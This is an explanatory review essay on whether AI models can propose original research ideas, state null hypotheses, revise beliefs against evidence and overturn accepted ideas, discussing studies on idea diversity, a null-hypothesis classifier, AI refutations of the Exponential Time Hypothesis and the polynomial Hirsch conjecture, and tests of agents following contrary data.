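That is modestly better than Claude's best result, but combinations drawn at random did better still, at 250.4. Nonsensical ideas can also be varied, so the case for the sampler depends on the quality of its ideas. Ten raters gave the sampler's ideas and Claude's the same average, 4.03, compared with 3.75 for the random combinations and 3.68 for Gemini's ideas. With ten ideas per method, such differences could easily be due to chance. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

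A test on later papers is more convincing. Using only papers from before 2025, the team shortlisted 10,000 combinations, less than 1% of those possible. When chosen on plausibility alone, the shortlist contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 were new, meaning that no earlier paper had contained all three blocks. Giving some weight to distance ($\beta$ = 0.4) raised the number of new ones to 40 but cut the total to 453. At $\beta$ = 0.6, the list contained only 16 new ones. The sampler gives distance even more weight, so most of its proposals are ideas that nobody had published within a year. All of them rearrange concepts already in the literature. Some may be overlooked and others may be worthless, and it will take years to find out which.

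The team also had an automated system develop ten ideas from each method into research reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of the ten finished reports were. None of the sampler's ideas shifted toward interpretability. A list of ideas can evidently become less varied while an AI system develops it.

Xu and colleagues tried withholding information. They suspected that a detailed description of a task pulls a model towards familiar approaches, so they had Claude Opus 5 write summaries that gave away varying amounts. Five models then produced 112 proposals per summary for each of twelve tasks, in biology, neuroscience, spacecraft trajectories and machine learning. All five had reasoning switched on. Xu and colleagues scored originality by how many of the $n$ proposals expressed the same idea:

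$$\text{originality} = 1 - \frac{\log |g|}{\log n}$$

Here $|g|$ is the size of the group that a proposal belongs to. With 112 proposals, an idea that appears once scores 1, and an idea that appears in all of them scores 0.

The new prompt averaged 0.955 with limited information and 0.926 with the full description, while the weakest rival prompt scored 0.598. A typical proposal shared its idea with five or six others under the weakest prompt, and with fewer than one other under either version of the new prompt, so most of the gain in variety came from the wording of the prompt. Hiding the details added a little more variety, and it had a larger effect on the best ideas. The top 1% of proposals scored 0.530 for creativity, a combination of originality, usefulness and non-obviousness, compared with 0.462 under the full description. Both figures have standard errors above 0.04, so the size of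 that benefit is uncertain.

Increasing variety also produces more weak proposals. To save computing time, Xu and colleagues trained a model on the results of 40,733 earlier proposals for the same tasks and used it to discard the weaker half of each new batch before testing. The remaining half included 82% of the most useful 5% of proposals. Adding both the variety step and this filter to an existing research system improved the final result on all five tasks they tried. For anomaly detection, the score rose from 0.629 to 0.679 with a method borrowed from the physics of superconductors.

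More elaborate creative techniques have not clearly helped. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a map of the relevant literature and four formal operations for changing it, such as drawing an analogy or linking two unconnected concepts. Over 40 topics, the agent's five ideas per topic were more distinct from one another than those from a single prompt, scoring 8.28 against 6.15 on GPT-5.4 and 8.80 against 7.94 on GLM-5.2. But the formal operations did not consistently improve quality compared with letting the agent revise its ideas freely.

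Xu and colleagues' approach has the best results so far, but it needs thousands of scored examples to learn from and a program that can score each proposal. Neither is available for the joint-liability puzzle. To test a single explanation of why borrowers repay, an economist may have to persuade a lender to change its contracts and then wait for the loans to fall due.

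## Whether AI models propose that an effect is absent

The explanations of loan repayment so far have all concerned why group members repay. A researcher could instead propose that joint liability has no effect on repayment, so lenders would be repaid just as often if members didn't have to cover each other's debts. If so, lenders could drop a rule that makes poor borrowers pay for their neighbours' bad luck.

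Bao and colleagues found that AI models are less likely than scientists to propose that an effect is absent. The researchers had too many hypotheses to read, so they trained a text classifier to find the null ones.

### How the classifier works

The classifier relies on word frequencies. It splits each hypothesis into words and gives each word a weight, using a method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight of a word $t$ in a text $d$ is

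$$w(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times the word appears in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number of texts that contain the word. In a collection of 2,000 texts, a word that appears in every one gets a weight of zero, because it can't help to tell them apart. A word that appears once in a text gets 0.69 if half the collection contains it and 4.6 if only 20 texts do. Programs of this kind often throw out very common words first, including "no" and "not". The Chicago team kept them, since they are the best clues to a null hypothesis.

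Four standard classification models then estimate the probability that the text is a null hypothesis. The linear support vector machine and logistic regression add up the evidence from individual words. The random forest and gradient boosting models each combine 100 decision trees, so they can also respond to combinations of words, such as "no" with "difference". The classifier averages the four estimates and counts the text as null if the average is above 0.5.

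The team had o3-mini write the training examples, 1,000 null hypotheses and 1,000 others. Two people checked 100 of each and agreed with every label. The team then trained the classifier on four-fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until every example had been tested. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time.

### Accuracy on real hypotheses

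That figure shows how well the classifier sorts o3-mini's examples. Hypotheses from real papers are probably harder.

The instructions to o3-mini defined a null hypothesis as a "default assumption" that a study tests and may reject. This is the statistical null, which researchers set up in order to reject, and it usually follows a formula such as "There is no significant difference in repayment between joint-liability and individual loans." A scientist who really expects an absence might instead write "Group and individual loans would perform equally well if lenders screened borrowers in the same way", which could be missed because it contains neither "no" nor "not". "Borrowers with no other source of credit repay more reliably" proposes an effect, but the word "no" could cause it to be mistaken for a claim of absence.

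Bao and colleagues also trained a second version of the classifier on examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The two versions agreed on 99.9% of 1,000 samples, half of them null, so using o3-mini to write the original examples made little difference. But two classifiers trained on AI-written examples could agree with each other and still disagree with a person reading hypotheses from real papers. The team's description of the classifier includes no comparison with human judgments.

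This is made worse by the fact that few real hypotheses are null, whereas half of the training examples were. Suppose that 1 in 100 real hypotheses is null and that the classifier gets 0.5% of each kind wrong. Out of 10,000 hypotheses, it will correctly flag nearly all of the 100 null ones and wrongly flag about 50 others, so about a third of those it flags will not be null. If only 1 in 1,000 is null, that share rises to about five-sixths.

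These mistakes could not by themselves have produced the gap between humans and models. If the classifier wrongly flags the same small share of everyone's hypotheses, it raises both rates by about the same amount, which makes the two rates look closer than they are. The comparison is unreliable only if the classifier's mistakes differ by source, for example if it misses more null hypotheses in AI text than in human text.

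The classifier may have recognized human null hypotheses more easily because o3-mini extracted them from the papers and may have reworded some, making them resemble the o3-mini examples that the classifier learned from. Null hypotheses written by Grok or LLaMA would not have this advantage. However, o3-mini was also one of the 26 models that proposed hypotheses, and its rate was below the human one too, so this is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. To settle the matter, people would have to label several thousand real hypotheses without knowing who wrote them, because a few hundred might include only a handful of null ones.

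### What the count showed

Scientists proposed null hypotheses infrequently, and each of the 26 models did so less often (p < 0.001). The deep research systems also rarely proposed them, even though they could search the web for what researchers in a field already believed.

Bao and colleagues show the rates in a chart but not in the text. The p value does not show how large the gap is, because with so many hypotheses even a small gap would be significant. For example, if humans and a model had each supplied 100,000 hypotheses, and 1,000 of the humans' and 800 of the model's were null, the p value would be far below 0.001. Bao and colleagues call the models "markedly worse", which suggests a bigger gap than in this example.

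The consistency of the result is more persuasive. The models came from eight companies, ranged from very small to very large, and included both reasoning and non-reasoning ones, yet all of them proposed null hypotheses less often than people did. But they all received the same prompt and puzzles. If either discouraged null hypotheses, it could have lowered all 26 rates.

### The file drawer

Bao and colleagues' main explanation is the file drawer problem. Scientists who find no effect often don't publish the study, so LLMs have little chance to learn from it.

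There is good evidence that null results often go unpublished. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Franco and colleagues that followed a set of social science experiments. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. The gap in write-ups arises before any editor sees the work. Many researchers who got null results apparently never wrote a paper that a model could be trained on.

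Even when published, null results are harder to find. Chauhan cites research showing that authors are less likely to mention negative findings in the title, abstract or keywords, the parts that most literature searches cover. This may be one reason web access did not help the deep research systems much.

Chauhan also tries to put a number on the distortion, with a measure called the null result gap:

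$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{presented as a success}) - \Pr(\text{true or replicable})$$

Both probabilities refer to hypotheses in the published literature. In psychology, papers present about 92% of hypotheses as successful, but only about 36% of the findings in a well-known set of 100 studies held up when other researchers repeated the studies, a gap of about 0.56. Chauhan estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

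A large gap is a reason to distrust published effects, but despite its name, this measure does not show how many null results are missing. If scientists published only positive findings and all of them were true, the gap would be zero, even though a model trained on those papers would never have seen a null result. Chauhan also argues that AI research systems could more than double the bias as they retrieve papers, write up ideas and evaluate them. That figure is the product of three assumed factors (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18), and Chauhan did not measure it in any AI system.

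The file drawer also doesn't explain why the models proposed null hypotheses less often than the humans did, though it can explain why both rates are low. The human hypotheses in the Chicago study came from papers, as did much of the models' scientific training text. A model that proposed null hypotheses as often as they appear in papers would therefore roughly match the humans.

Bao and colleagues suggest that LLMs compress what they read, which makes rare forms of reasoning even rarer. Suppose that 3 in 100 papers on a type of question propose that an effect is absent. A model that matched the literature's proportions would propose this 3 times in 100, but a model that always gave the most typical answer never would. Preference tuning, which Bisht and colleagues blame for the convergence of AI ideas, could push a model towards the typical answer in the same way.

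Another possibility is that preprints contain more null hypotheses than journal articles do, because posting a preprint doesn't require an editor's approval. A model trained mostly on journal articles could then propose null hypotheses exactly as often as those articles do, and still propose them less often than preprint authors. But the figures from Franco and colleagues suggest that this explains only part of the gap, since studies that are never written up are missing from preprint servers too.

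### Knowing what a field expects

The second explanation is that models may not know which effects a field expects, and an effect's absence is worth proposing only when people expect the effect. Bao and colleagues argue that a model needs this knowledge to propose a meaningful null hypothesis, and that written text is a poor source for it. Much of it is in failed experiments, rejected grant applications, and laboratories' informal lists of things not to try.

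This is plausible for laboratory techniques, where a biologist may know from a colleague that a certain antibody doesn't work even though no paper mentions it. It is less plausible for a question like the one about loans, where the expectation has been published. The Chicago team gives this puzzle as an example, and the context supplied with it explains that group loans have often had better repayment rates than individual loans to similar borrowers, so any model that reads it has been told what people expect.

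Deep research systems also rarely proposed a null hypothesis, even though Bao and colleagues acknowledge that a web search could presumably show them what a field expected. This result counts against the explanation that models rarely proposed that an effect is absent because they lacked that knowledge.

Bao and colleagues compare the models' shortfall with a human one found in experiments by Adams and colleagues (2021), where people asked to improve something tended to overlook the option of removing a part. According to Bao and colleagues, humans overlook absences because of where they direct their attention, while models do so because the evidence is missing from their training data. Their own classifier gives a reason to doubt that humans and models differ in this way.

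### Writing a null hypothesis on request

To build the classifier, the team had o3-mini generate 1,000 null hypotheses. Two people checked a sample of 100 and accepted every one. When asked simply for hypotheses, the same model proposed null ones less often than humans did. o3-mini can evidently state that an effect is absent but seldom does so unless asked, which looks much more like a matter of attention than of missing evidence.

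It also rules out the plainest reading of the paper's first title, that AI lacks the imagination to negate. But stating an absence takes very little imagination, since anyone can put "no" in front of a claimed effect. The hard part is choosing an absence that matters. No economist would bother to test "The colour of the application form has no effect on repayment", which is probably true, whereas "Joint liability has no effect on repayment" would challenge a rule that many lenders depend on.

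Hypotheses like the one about the form are endless, and the classifier counts them the same as the one about joint liability. A model could therefore exceed the human rate by writing trivial null hypotheses, which would make it less useful. For the same reason, the human rate isn't a good target for models. The people who checked o3-mini's examples judged only whether the labels were right, so their approval isn't evidence that o3-mini can find an absence worth studying.

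Recognising an absence in data is a separate skill, and at least one newer model has shown it. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can discover new scientific insights, includes a research log from Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model. The agent was trying to predict how brain activity differs when people hear a coherent story rather than a scrambled one. It tested whether the difference depends on a signal that builds up over 20 to 40 seconds, and recorded "no cross-validated gain", meaning that adding the signal did not improve predictions for data the agent had held back.

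A second idea, that the brain responds to how new each word is, slightly improved the predictions for eight stories. When the agent refitted the model to four stories of other kinds, the estimated effect changed direction, and the agent wrote that it was not claiming the effect. A careful researcher should do the same, though many would have been tempted to report the result from the first eight stories. But in both cases the agent first proposed an effect and gave it up when the data went against it, whereas the Chicago study was about what models propose before they have any data.

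### What the prompt and the puzzles encouraged

The word "publishable" in the models' prompt may also have lowered the rate by steering them away from null hypotheses. If so, the low rate shows only that the models understood the request. Human authors want to publish too, but they did not write their hypotheses in response to a prompt containing that word.

The prompt also asked for "feasible" hypotheses, which gives a model a reason to propose an effect rather than its absence, because establishing an absence usually takes a larger study than detecting a sizeable effect. Suppose that borrowers repay 90% of group loans. If they repay only 80% of individual loans, a researcher needs about 200 loans of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they repay both types equally often, the researcher needs about 1,700 of each to rule out a difference of more than three percentage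 points.

The puzzles may have mattered even more. In the team's example, the model is asked why joint-liability loans achieve higher repayment rates than individual loans to similar borrowers. "They don't" is not an acceptable answer, because it contradicts the facts supplied in the context. The model could still propose a narrower absence, for instance that shared liability contributes nothing and groups repay well because they meet every week. But the wording encourages it to name a cause, and most answers that name a cause propose an effect.

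This wording came partly from the study's design. The prompt for extracting puzzles gave o3-mini three examples of good ones. One was the puzzle about androgens, and the other two were about how to improve a type of deep learning model and how best to combine information from several sensors. None of the three leaves much room for the answer that there is no effect. A model that follows these examples will tend to produce "how" and "why" questions, even from a paper about whether an effect exists.

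The leakage filter probably removed some of the remaining "whether" questions. Bao and colleagues explain that a puzzle such as "does A increase B?" can be almost the same as the hypothesis behind it, and they designed the filter to catch such cases. The filter would discard this puzzle if the authors' hypothesis was that A increases B, and probably also if it was that A does *not* increase B, since embeddings place a claim and its denial close together. This is a reasonable way to stop models from seeing the authors' answers, but it means the study tended to exclude the questions to which "no" is the most natural answer.

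The human hypotheses also pose a problem for the comparison, because they came from finished papers and may have been revised to fit the results. Suppose an economist expects joint liability to raise repayment, runs a trial, and finds no difference. The preprint's introduction may then propose that joint liability has no effect, as if the economist had thought so all along. The classifier would count this as a human null hypothesis, even though it came from the data. The models had no data to draw on. If two-thirds of the human null hypotheses arose this way, scientists would propose absences in advance at only a third of the measured rate.

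The extraction could also have understated the human rate, because it kept only the hypotheses central to each paper. Scientists often make minor claims of absence, for example that two groups of borrowers did not differ before a trial began. Leaving these out was sensible, since they are rarely the point of a paper, but the omission makes it hard to tell whether the published comparison favours the humans or the models.

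### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most of these possibilities would be easy to test. Researchers could take a set of papers and write two versions of each puzzle, one asking why joint-liability loans do better and the other asking whether joint liability affects repayment at all. They could give both versions to the same models, with and without the word "publishable" in the prompt. If the true rate of null hypotheses rose from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 hypotheses for each version would usually be enough to detect the increase.

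A sharp rise in null hypotheses with the neutral puzzles would mean that the original questions were suppressing them. If the rate stayed low in every version, the explanations based on training would look stronger. The test should include models from 2026, since the Chicago team used none.

The human comparison also needs repair. Researchers could give the same puzzles and instructions to scientists who have not seen any results, or take the human hypotheses from registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before data collection begins. If an economist changes the hypothesis after filing such a plan, readers can see the change.

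Asking models directly for null hypotheses would test a different ability. The request would have to be more demanding than the one o3-mini received. A model could be told to name an effect that most people in a field expect and argue that it is absent. Experts could then rate these proposals and null hypotheses from human papers without knowing which were which. If the models' proposals were rated as highly as the human ones, a scientist who wanted null hypotheses would only need to ask a model for them. If the models' proposals were mostly trivial, that would support the idea that models don't know which absences matter.

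*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test of whether LLMs expect too many effects to be real. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, give LLMs only what was known when each trial began, and ask for the probability that it would succeed. The paper predicts that LLMs will be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

That prediction is too easy to confirm. Even an unbiased forecaster who gave every trial a 50% chance would look too optimistic about the failures and too pessimistic about the successes. It would be better to compare the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded. If LLMs' forecasts averaged 60% and only 40% of the trials succeeded, the LLMs would be overestimating success. The trials should also have ended after the models' training cutoff, because otherwise their training data might include the results.

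If LLMs were good at predicting which treatments fail, the file drawer would be a less convincing explanation for why they don't propose that effects are absent, because they would be able to identify many absent effects and still not propose them. Overconfident forecasts would fit the file drawer explanation better but would not prove it, since developers also tune models to give encouraging answers.

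The most direct test would be to change the training data. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that well-organised records of failure would correct the bias, and Bao and colleagues want developers to train models on registered reports, replication archives and laboratory notebooks. Researchers could give one copy of an open model extra training on such material and another copy the same amount of ordinary papers, then test both on the neutral puzzles. To be convincing, the first copy would have to propose more absences than the second on subjects that its extra material did not cover, because otherwise it might only be repeating failures from that material.

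## Whether AI can reject an accepted idea

The researchers who traced most stomach ulcers to a bacterium overturned an accepted idea by proposing an effect that few doctors had expected. The null hypotheses that Bao and colleagues counted therefore represent only a small part of how scientists reject accepted ideas.

Joint-liability loans can illustrate the rest. An economist who suggests, before any trial, that joint liability has no effect on repayment proposes a null hypothesis. An economist who finds one lender whose groups repay worse than its individual borrowers has disproved the conjecture that groups always repay at least as well. (A conjecture is a general claim not yet proved or refuted.) An economist who thinks members repay to keep their neighbours' respect should drop that hypothesis after learning that members who have moved to another town repay just as reliably. Replacing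 a framework goes further because it changes what needs explaining. An economist might come to see a village as a network of favours and old debts in which the bank's loan hardly matters, and lose interest in why groups repay it.

The Chicago study measured only null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues gave the models no conjectures to test and no data that could have counted against a proposal, and their classifier could not have recognised a new framework.

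### Disproving a conjecture

In October 2026, AI models refuted an assumption on which much of theoretical computer science relied. The assumption concerns 3-SAT, a type of puzzle in which the goal is to determine whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. For a wedding host, one condition might be "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol".

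With $n$ choices there are $2^n$ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work of trying them all. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but with every method known before October, adding some fixed number of choices still doubled the time. Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured in 1999 that no method can avoid this doubling. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant $c$ above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in about $2^{cn}$ steps.

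An algorithm from OpenAI does escape it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes its running time as growing roughly like

$$\exp\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

The exponent is $n$ divided by a quantity that keeps growing, though very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring constants, the exponent is a quarter of $n$ when there are $2^{16}$ choices (about 65,000), a tenth of $n$ when there are $2^{100}$, and a hundredth of $n$ when there are $2^{10{,}000}$. The fraction eventually falls below any value of $c$, so the hypothesis is false.

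OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and two days later Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called it the week's big news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic had independently reached a similar result. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. There is also a version of the proof that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify.

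Neither algorithm has any practical use, because any puzzle large enough for it to help would have far more parts than the observable universe has atoms (roughly $2^{266}$). Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method simply tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ choices and conditions. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the type Anthropic used can beat existing ones below about $2^{6000}$ choices.

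The effect on theory is much larger. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) say that hundreds if not thousands of published results depend on the hypothesis. A typical one shows that some other problem has no fast solution, provided that 3-SAT has none. To rescue such results, they use a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to ruling out exponents such as $n^{0.9}$, or any other power of $n$ below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict this assumption, because $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is larger than any of those powers once $n is big enough. They also show that the usual way of deriving hardness results still works from the weaker assumption.

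Computer scientists had built on the unproven Exponential Time Hypothesis for a quarter of a century, so its refutation is good evidence that AI can overturn an idea that a field relies on. The Chicago classifier would nevertheless have missed the refutation, because rejecting a hypothesis that no fast algorithm exists means showing that one does.

Another disproof, of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, followed on 24 November. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, like the cube, in any number of dimensions. Any corner of a cube can be reached from any other by following at most three edges. Hirsch asked whether the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, which is 6 − 3 = 3 for a cube, is always enough. Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that it is not, with a polytope that needs about 5% more.

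That left a weaker conjecture. Let $\Delta(d,n)$ be the largest number of edges that the ant could need on any polytope with $d$ dimensions and $n$ sides, if it always takes the shortest route. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture holds that

$$\Delta(d,n) \le f(d,n)$$

for some polynomial $f$, such as $n^2 d$, so that routes cannot become enormously long as polytopes get more complicated. OpenAI's models constructed polytopes whose routes outgrow every polynomial.

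The result matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest flight schedule for an airline. In its textbook form, the method moves along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner. If even the shortest route is too long, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the method fast in every case. But Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest polytope in the construction has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions and that real software doesn't follow the textbook method. Software commonly shifts the limits slightly, which Huiberts and colleagues had already shown to make the method fast.

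The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was not widely accepted. Huiberts recalls that some researchers expected it to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) describes running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. Kalai later ran another on the sunflower conjecture, a claim about patterns in large collections of sets. OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture on the same day as the Hirsch disproof, so its models could evidently prove conjectures as well as find counterexamples.

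Some disproofs are much easier to check. In *Reflexive polytopes can have doubly exponentially many vertices* (2026), mathematicians used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find an eight-dimensional polytope with 1,371 sides. A conjecture had put the limit for polytopes of its class at $6^4$, or 1,296. Anyone with standard software and a home computer can confirm the count.

AI models can evidently disprove conjectures that had been open for years, yet every model in the Chicago study proposed null hypotheses less often than scientists did. This may be partly because many of the Chicago puzzles were worded as questions about *why* or *how* an effect occurs, whereas the task with an open conjecture is to find out *whether* it is true. The comparison is only weak evidence that the puzzles discouraged null hypotheses, because the mathematical results come from newer models and a different subject.

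People already knew that all these conjectures were unproved, which made them obvious targets. Anthropic's claim of "no human input" covers the search for the algorithm, but in its statement Anthropic doesn't say who chose the problem. It would be harder for an AI to identify, unprompted, an idea that nobody thinks to question.

### Dropping a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it

When an experiment's result conflicts with a hypothesis, a scientist has to notice the conflict and act on it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI agents do this, using tasks in eight areas, most of them in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks were routine procedures, such as simulating a molten material. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as the structure of an unknown molecule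 or the layout of an electrical circuit.

In one task, the agent must identify the metals dissolved in a small sample of a solution. Adding chloride to a silver solution produces a white solid. If the agent suspects silver but no solid forms when it adds chloride, it should give up on silver or find a reason why the test failed.

The team ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times. Each model worked in two set-ups, one of which required it to write out its reasoning between actions. The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the runs with written reasoning as, for example, stating a hypothesis, testing it or revising a belief. On 25 of these runs, its labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time.

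In 68% of the labelled runs, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 53% they stated hypotheses that they never tested. In 71% they never revised a belief, and in only 26% they revised one because of contrary evidence. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, who worked on the study, told Science News (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*) that the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when there is clear contrary evidence.

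These percentages make the agents' failures sound more frequent than they were. Science News explains that the 68% refers to runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, so longer runs are more likely to be counted. If each run had 22 results, an agent that overlooked one result in twenty would ignore evidence in about 68% of runs. The 26% is also a share of all runs, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and the agent had nothing to drop. If that was true of half the runs, agents changed course in about half of the runs where they should have. Science News describes the 26% as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence, which is a different quantity.

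The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, especially GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B as a reasoning model, so Science News goes too far in saying that the test has yet to include reasoning models. But none of the three resembles the best models now available.

Ríos-García and colleagues think a better set-up would not fix the problem. In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, the AI models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of set-up for only 1.5%. They also started agents off with steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped with a routine task like building a prediction model, but agents identifying metals or molecules improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

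However, neither set-up required an agent to state how strongly it believed a hypothesis. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that does. An agent that could only make plans went from hypotheses to tests and evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and revising it. Under the protocol, the agent recorded a level of belief for every hypothesis and linked each change to specific evidence. This makes it much easier for a person to see why an agent abandoned an idea, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent was right to do so, because an agent can follow the protocol correctly and still misread the evidence.

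Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, ran a cleaner test with newer models. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they made versions of the data files in which the evidence for the correct answer was intact, missing or reversed. They used a calculation chosen in advance to confirm what each version supported, so they knew when an agent should change its answer.

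With the original data, agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly on average. They answered 83% correctly with no data, which shows how much they already knew. When the evidence contradicted the original answer, they followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Two versions of GPT-5.6 followed the evidence in 65% and 63% of runs.

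Agents also gave accepted answers when the evidence for them was missing. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. The textbook answer is PECAM1, which Zhang and Li had deleted from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left". The test format was partly responsible, since agents had to pick one of the answers. When Zhang and Li let agents answer that the data were insufficient, they gave the accepted answer less than half as often.

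Keeping a well-established answer can be sensible. If a single dataset suggested that PECAM1 marks a different cell type, a biologist would probably suspect a sample mix-up. But a biologist would also mention the conflict, and the agents did not in most of the runs where they kept the original answer. The agents followed reversals that contradicted no textbook, such as a change in cell-type proportions, only slightly more often (67%).

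Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes, so that the agents had the same evidence but could no longer recognise the genes. The share of runs in which the Claude agents followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could read the evidence, but what they had learned in training had sometimes kept them from following it. This is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to question accepted ideas, because those are the ideas a model will have read about most often.

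More capable models may not be better at following reversed evidence. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, did so most often (72%), ahead of Opus 5.5 (59%) and Sonnet 5 (52%). The order could be partly due to chance, since each model had only 54 runs on the same 18 questions, but it fits the idea that a model with more knowledge has more reason to doubt data that contradicts what it knows.

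To reduce bias, a laboratory could hide the names of genes or compounds from an agent, just as clinical trials often hide from doctors which patients received the drug. This won't work when the analysis depends on knowing what the gene does. Neither study gave human scientists the same tasks, so it is unclear how far the agents fall short of people, who can also be reluctant to give up their favourite theories.

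### Replacing a framework

In the 1820s, Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois then explained why, by relating such formulas to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that mathematicians have nearly forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra and spread through mathematics and physics.

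The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis resembles Abel's result more than Galois's theory, because it removed an assumption but kept the framework. Researchers such as Brunner and colleagues still judge how hard a problem is by comparing it with 3-SAT, and have changed only what they assume about 3-SAT.

Several writers argue that AI, or at least current AI, cannot do what Galois did. *Creativity in Machine Learning*, from the van der Schaar Lab, uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining existing ideas, exploring what a set of rules allows, and transforming the rules. On this view, AI models can combine and explore but struggle to revise the problem itself because of how developers train them.

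In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) makes the stronger claim that LLMs are structurally incapable of rejecting an accepted idea. Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy accepts that AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering deduction, but he argues that it lacks a mechanism for abduction, which means coming up with a new explanation. His example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with very little data to find patterns in. A modern LLM could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's premises, but in Zahavy's view it could not have produced the premises. He suggests that models need something like physical experience, which they could get from realistic simulations of the world.

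The claim is wrong if it covers explanations in general. An LLM that suggests that borrowers repay to keep their neighbours' respect has proposed an explanation, and Ríos-García and colleagues found agents forming hypotheses from evidence in 65% of runs. The claim is more plausible if it covers only new axioms, but then it is very hard to test. Every current LLM has been trained on texts about general relativity. A fair test would train a model only on texts from before 1907, when Einstein realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and then ask it about gravity. Even if the model failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1907 would have failed too.

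The argument that physical experience is necessary is also incomplete. Einstein had presumably never fallen off a roof. He imagined it, using facts about falling that people had already written down. Zahavy would need to show that a model cannot do the same from a written description.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), objects to training LLMs by supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples that people give it. He argues that this can never lead to a discovery, since a discovery is by definition not among the examples.

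The best reply to Sutton's argument is that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. They also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, however the model reaches them. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, went well beyond human play in this way. Nobody had published an algorithm like Anthropic's or OpenAI's for 3-SAT before October 2026, so the models cannot have copied one. Sutton's argument may well be right about purely supervised learning, but it no longer describes the leading models.

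This reply does not refute Klainerman's version of the objection, because his version is about the reward. A chess program can learn from winning and losing, but Klainerman asks what loss function (the measure of a model's errors that training is meant to reduce) could have led anyone to algebra, evolution or quantum mechanics, or by small improvements from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. He argues that an optimisation process may find surprising things within a space of possibilities, but that people have to define the space.

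A process can lead to new concepts even if its goal doesn't include them. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms to leave descendants, and contains no formula for discovering algebra, yet it produced brains that discovered algebra. This example shows only that it is possible. Natural selection took billions of years, so Klainerman is entitled to ask for evidence that training an AI model can lead to new concepts in a reasonable time.

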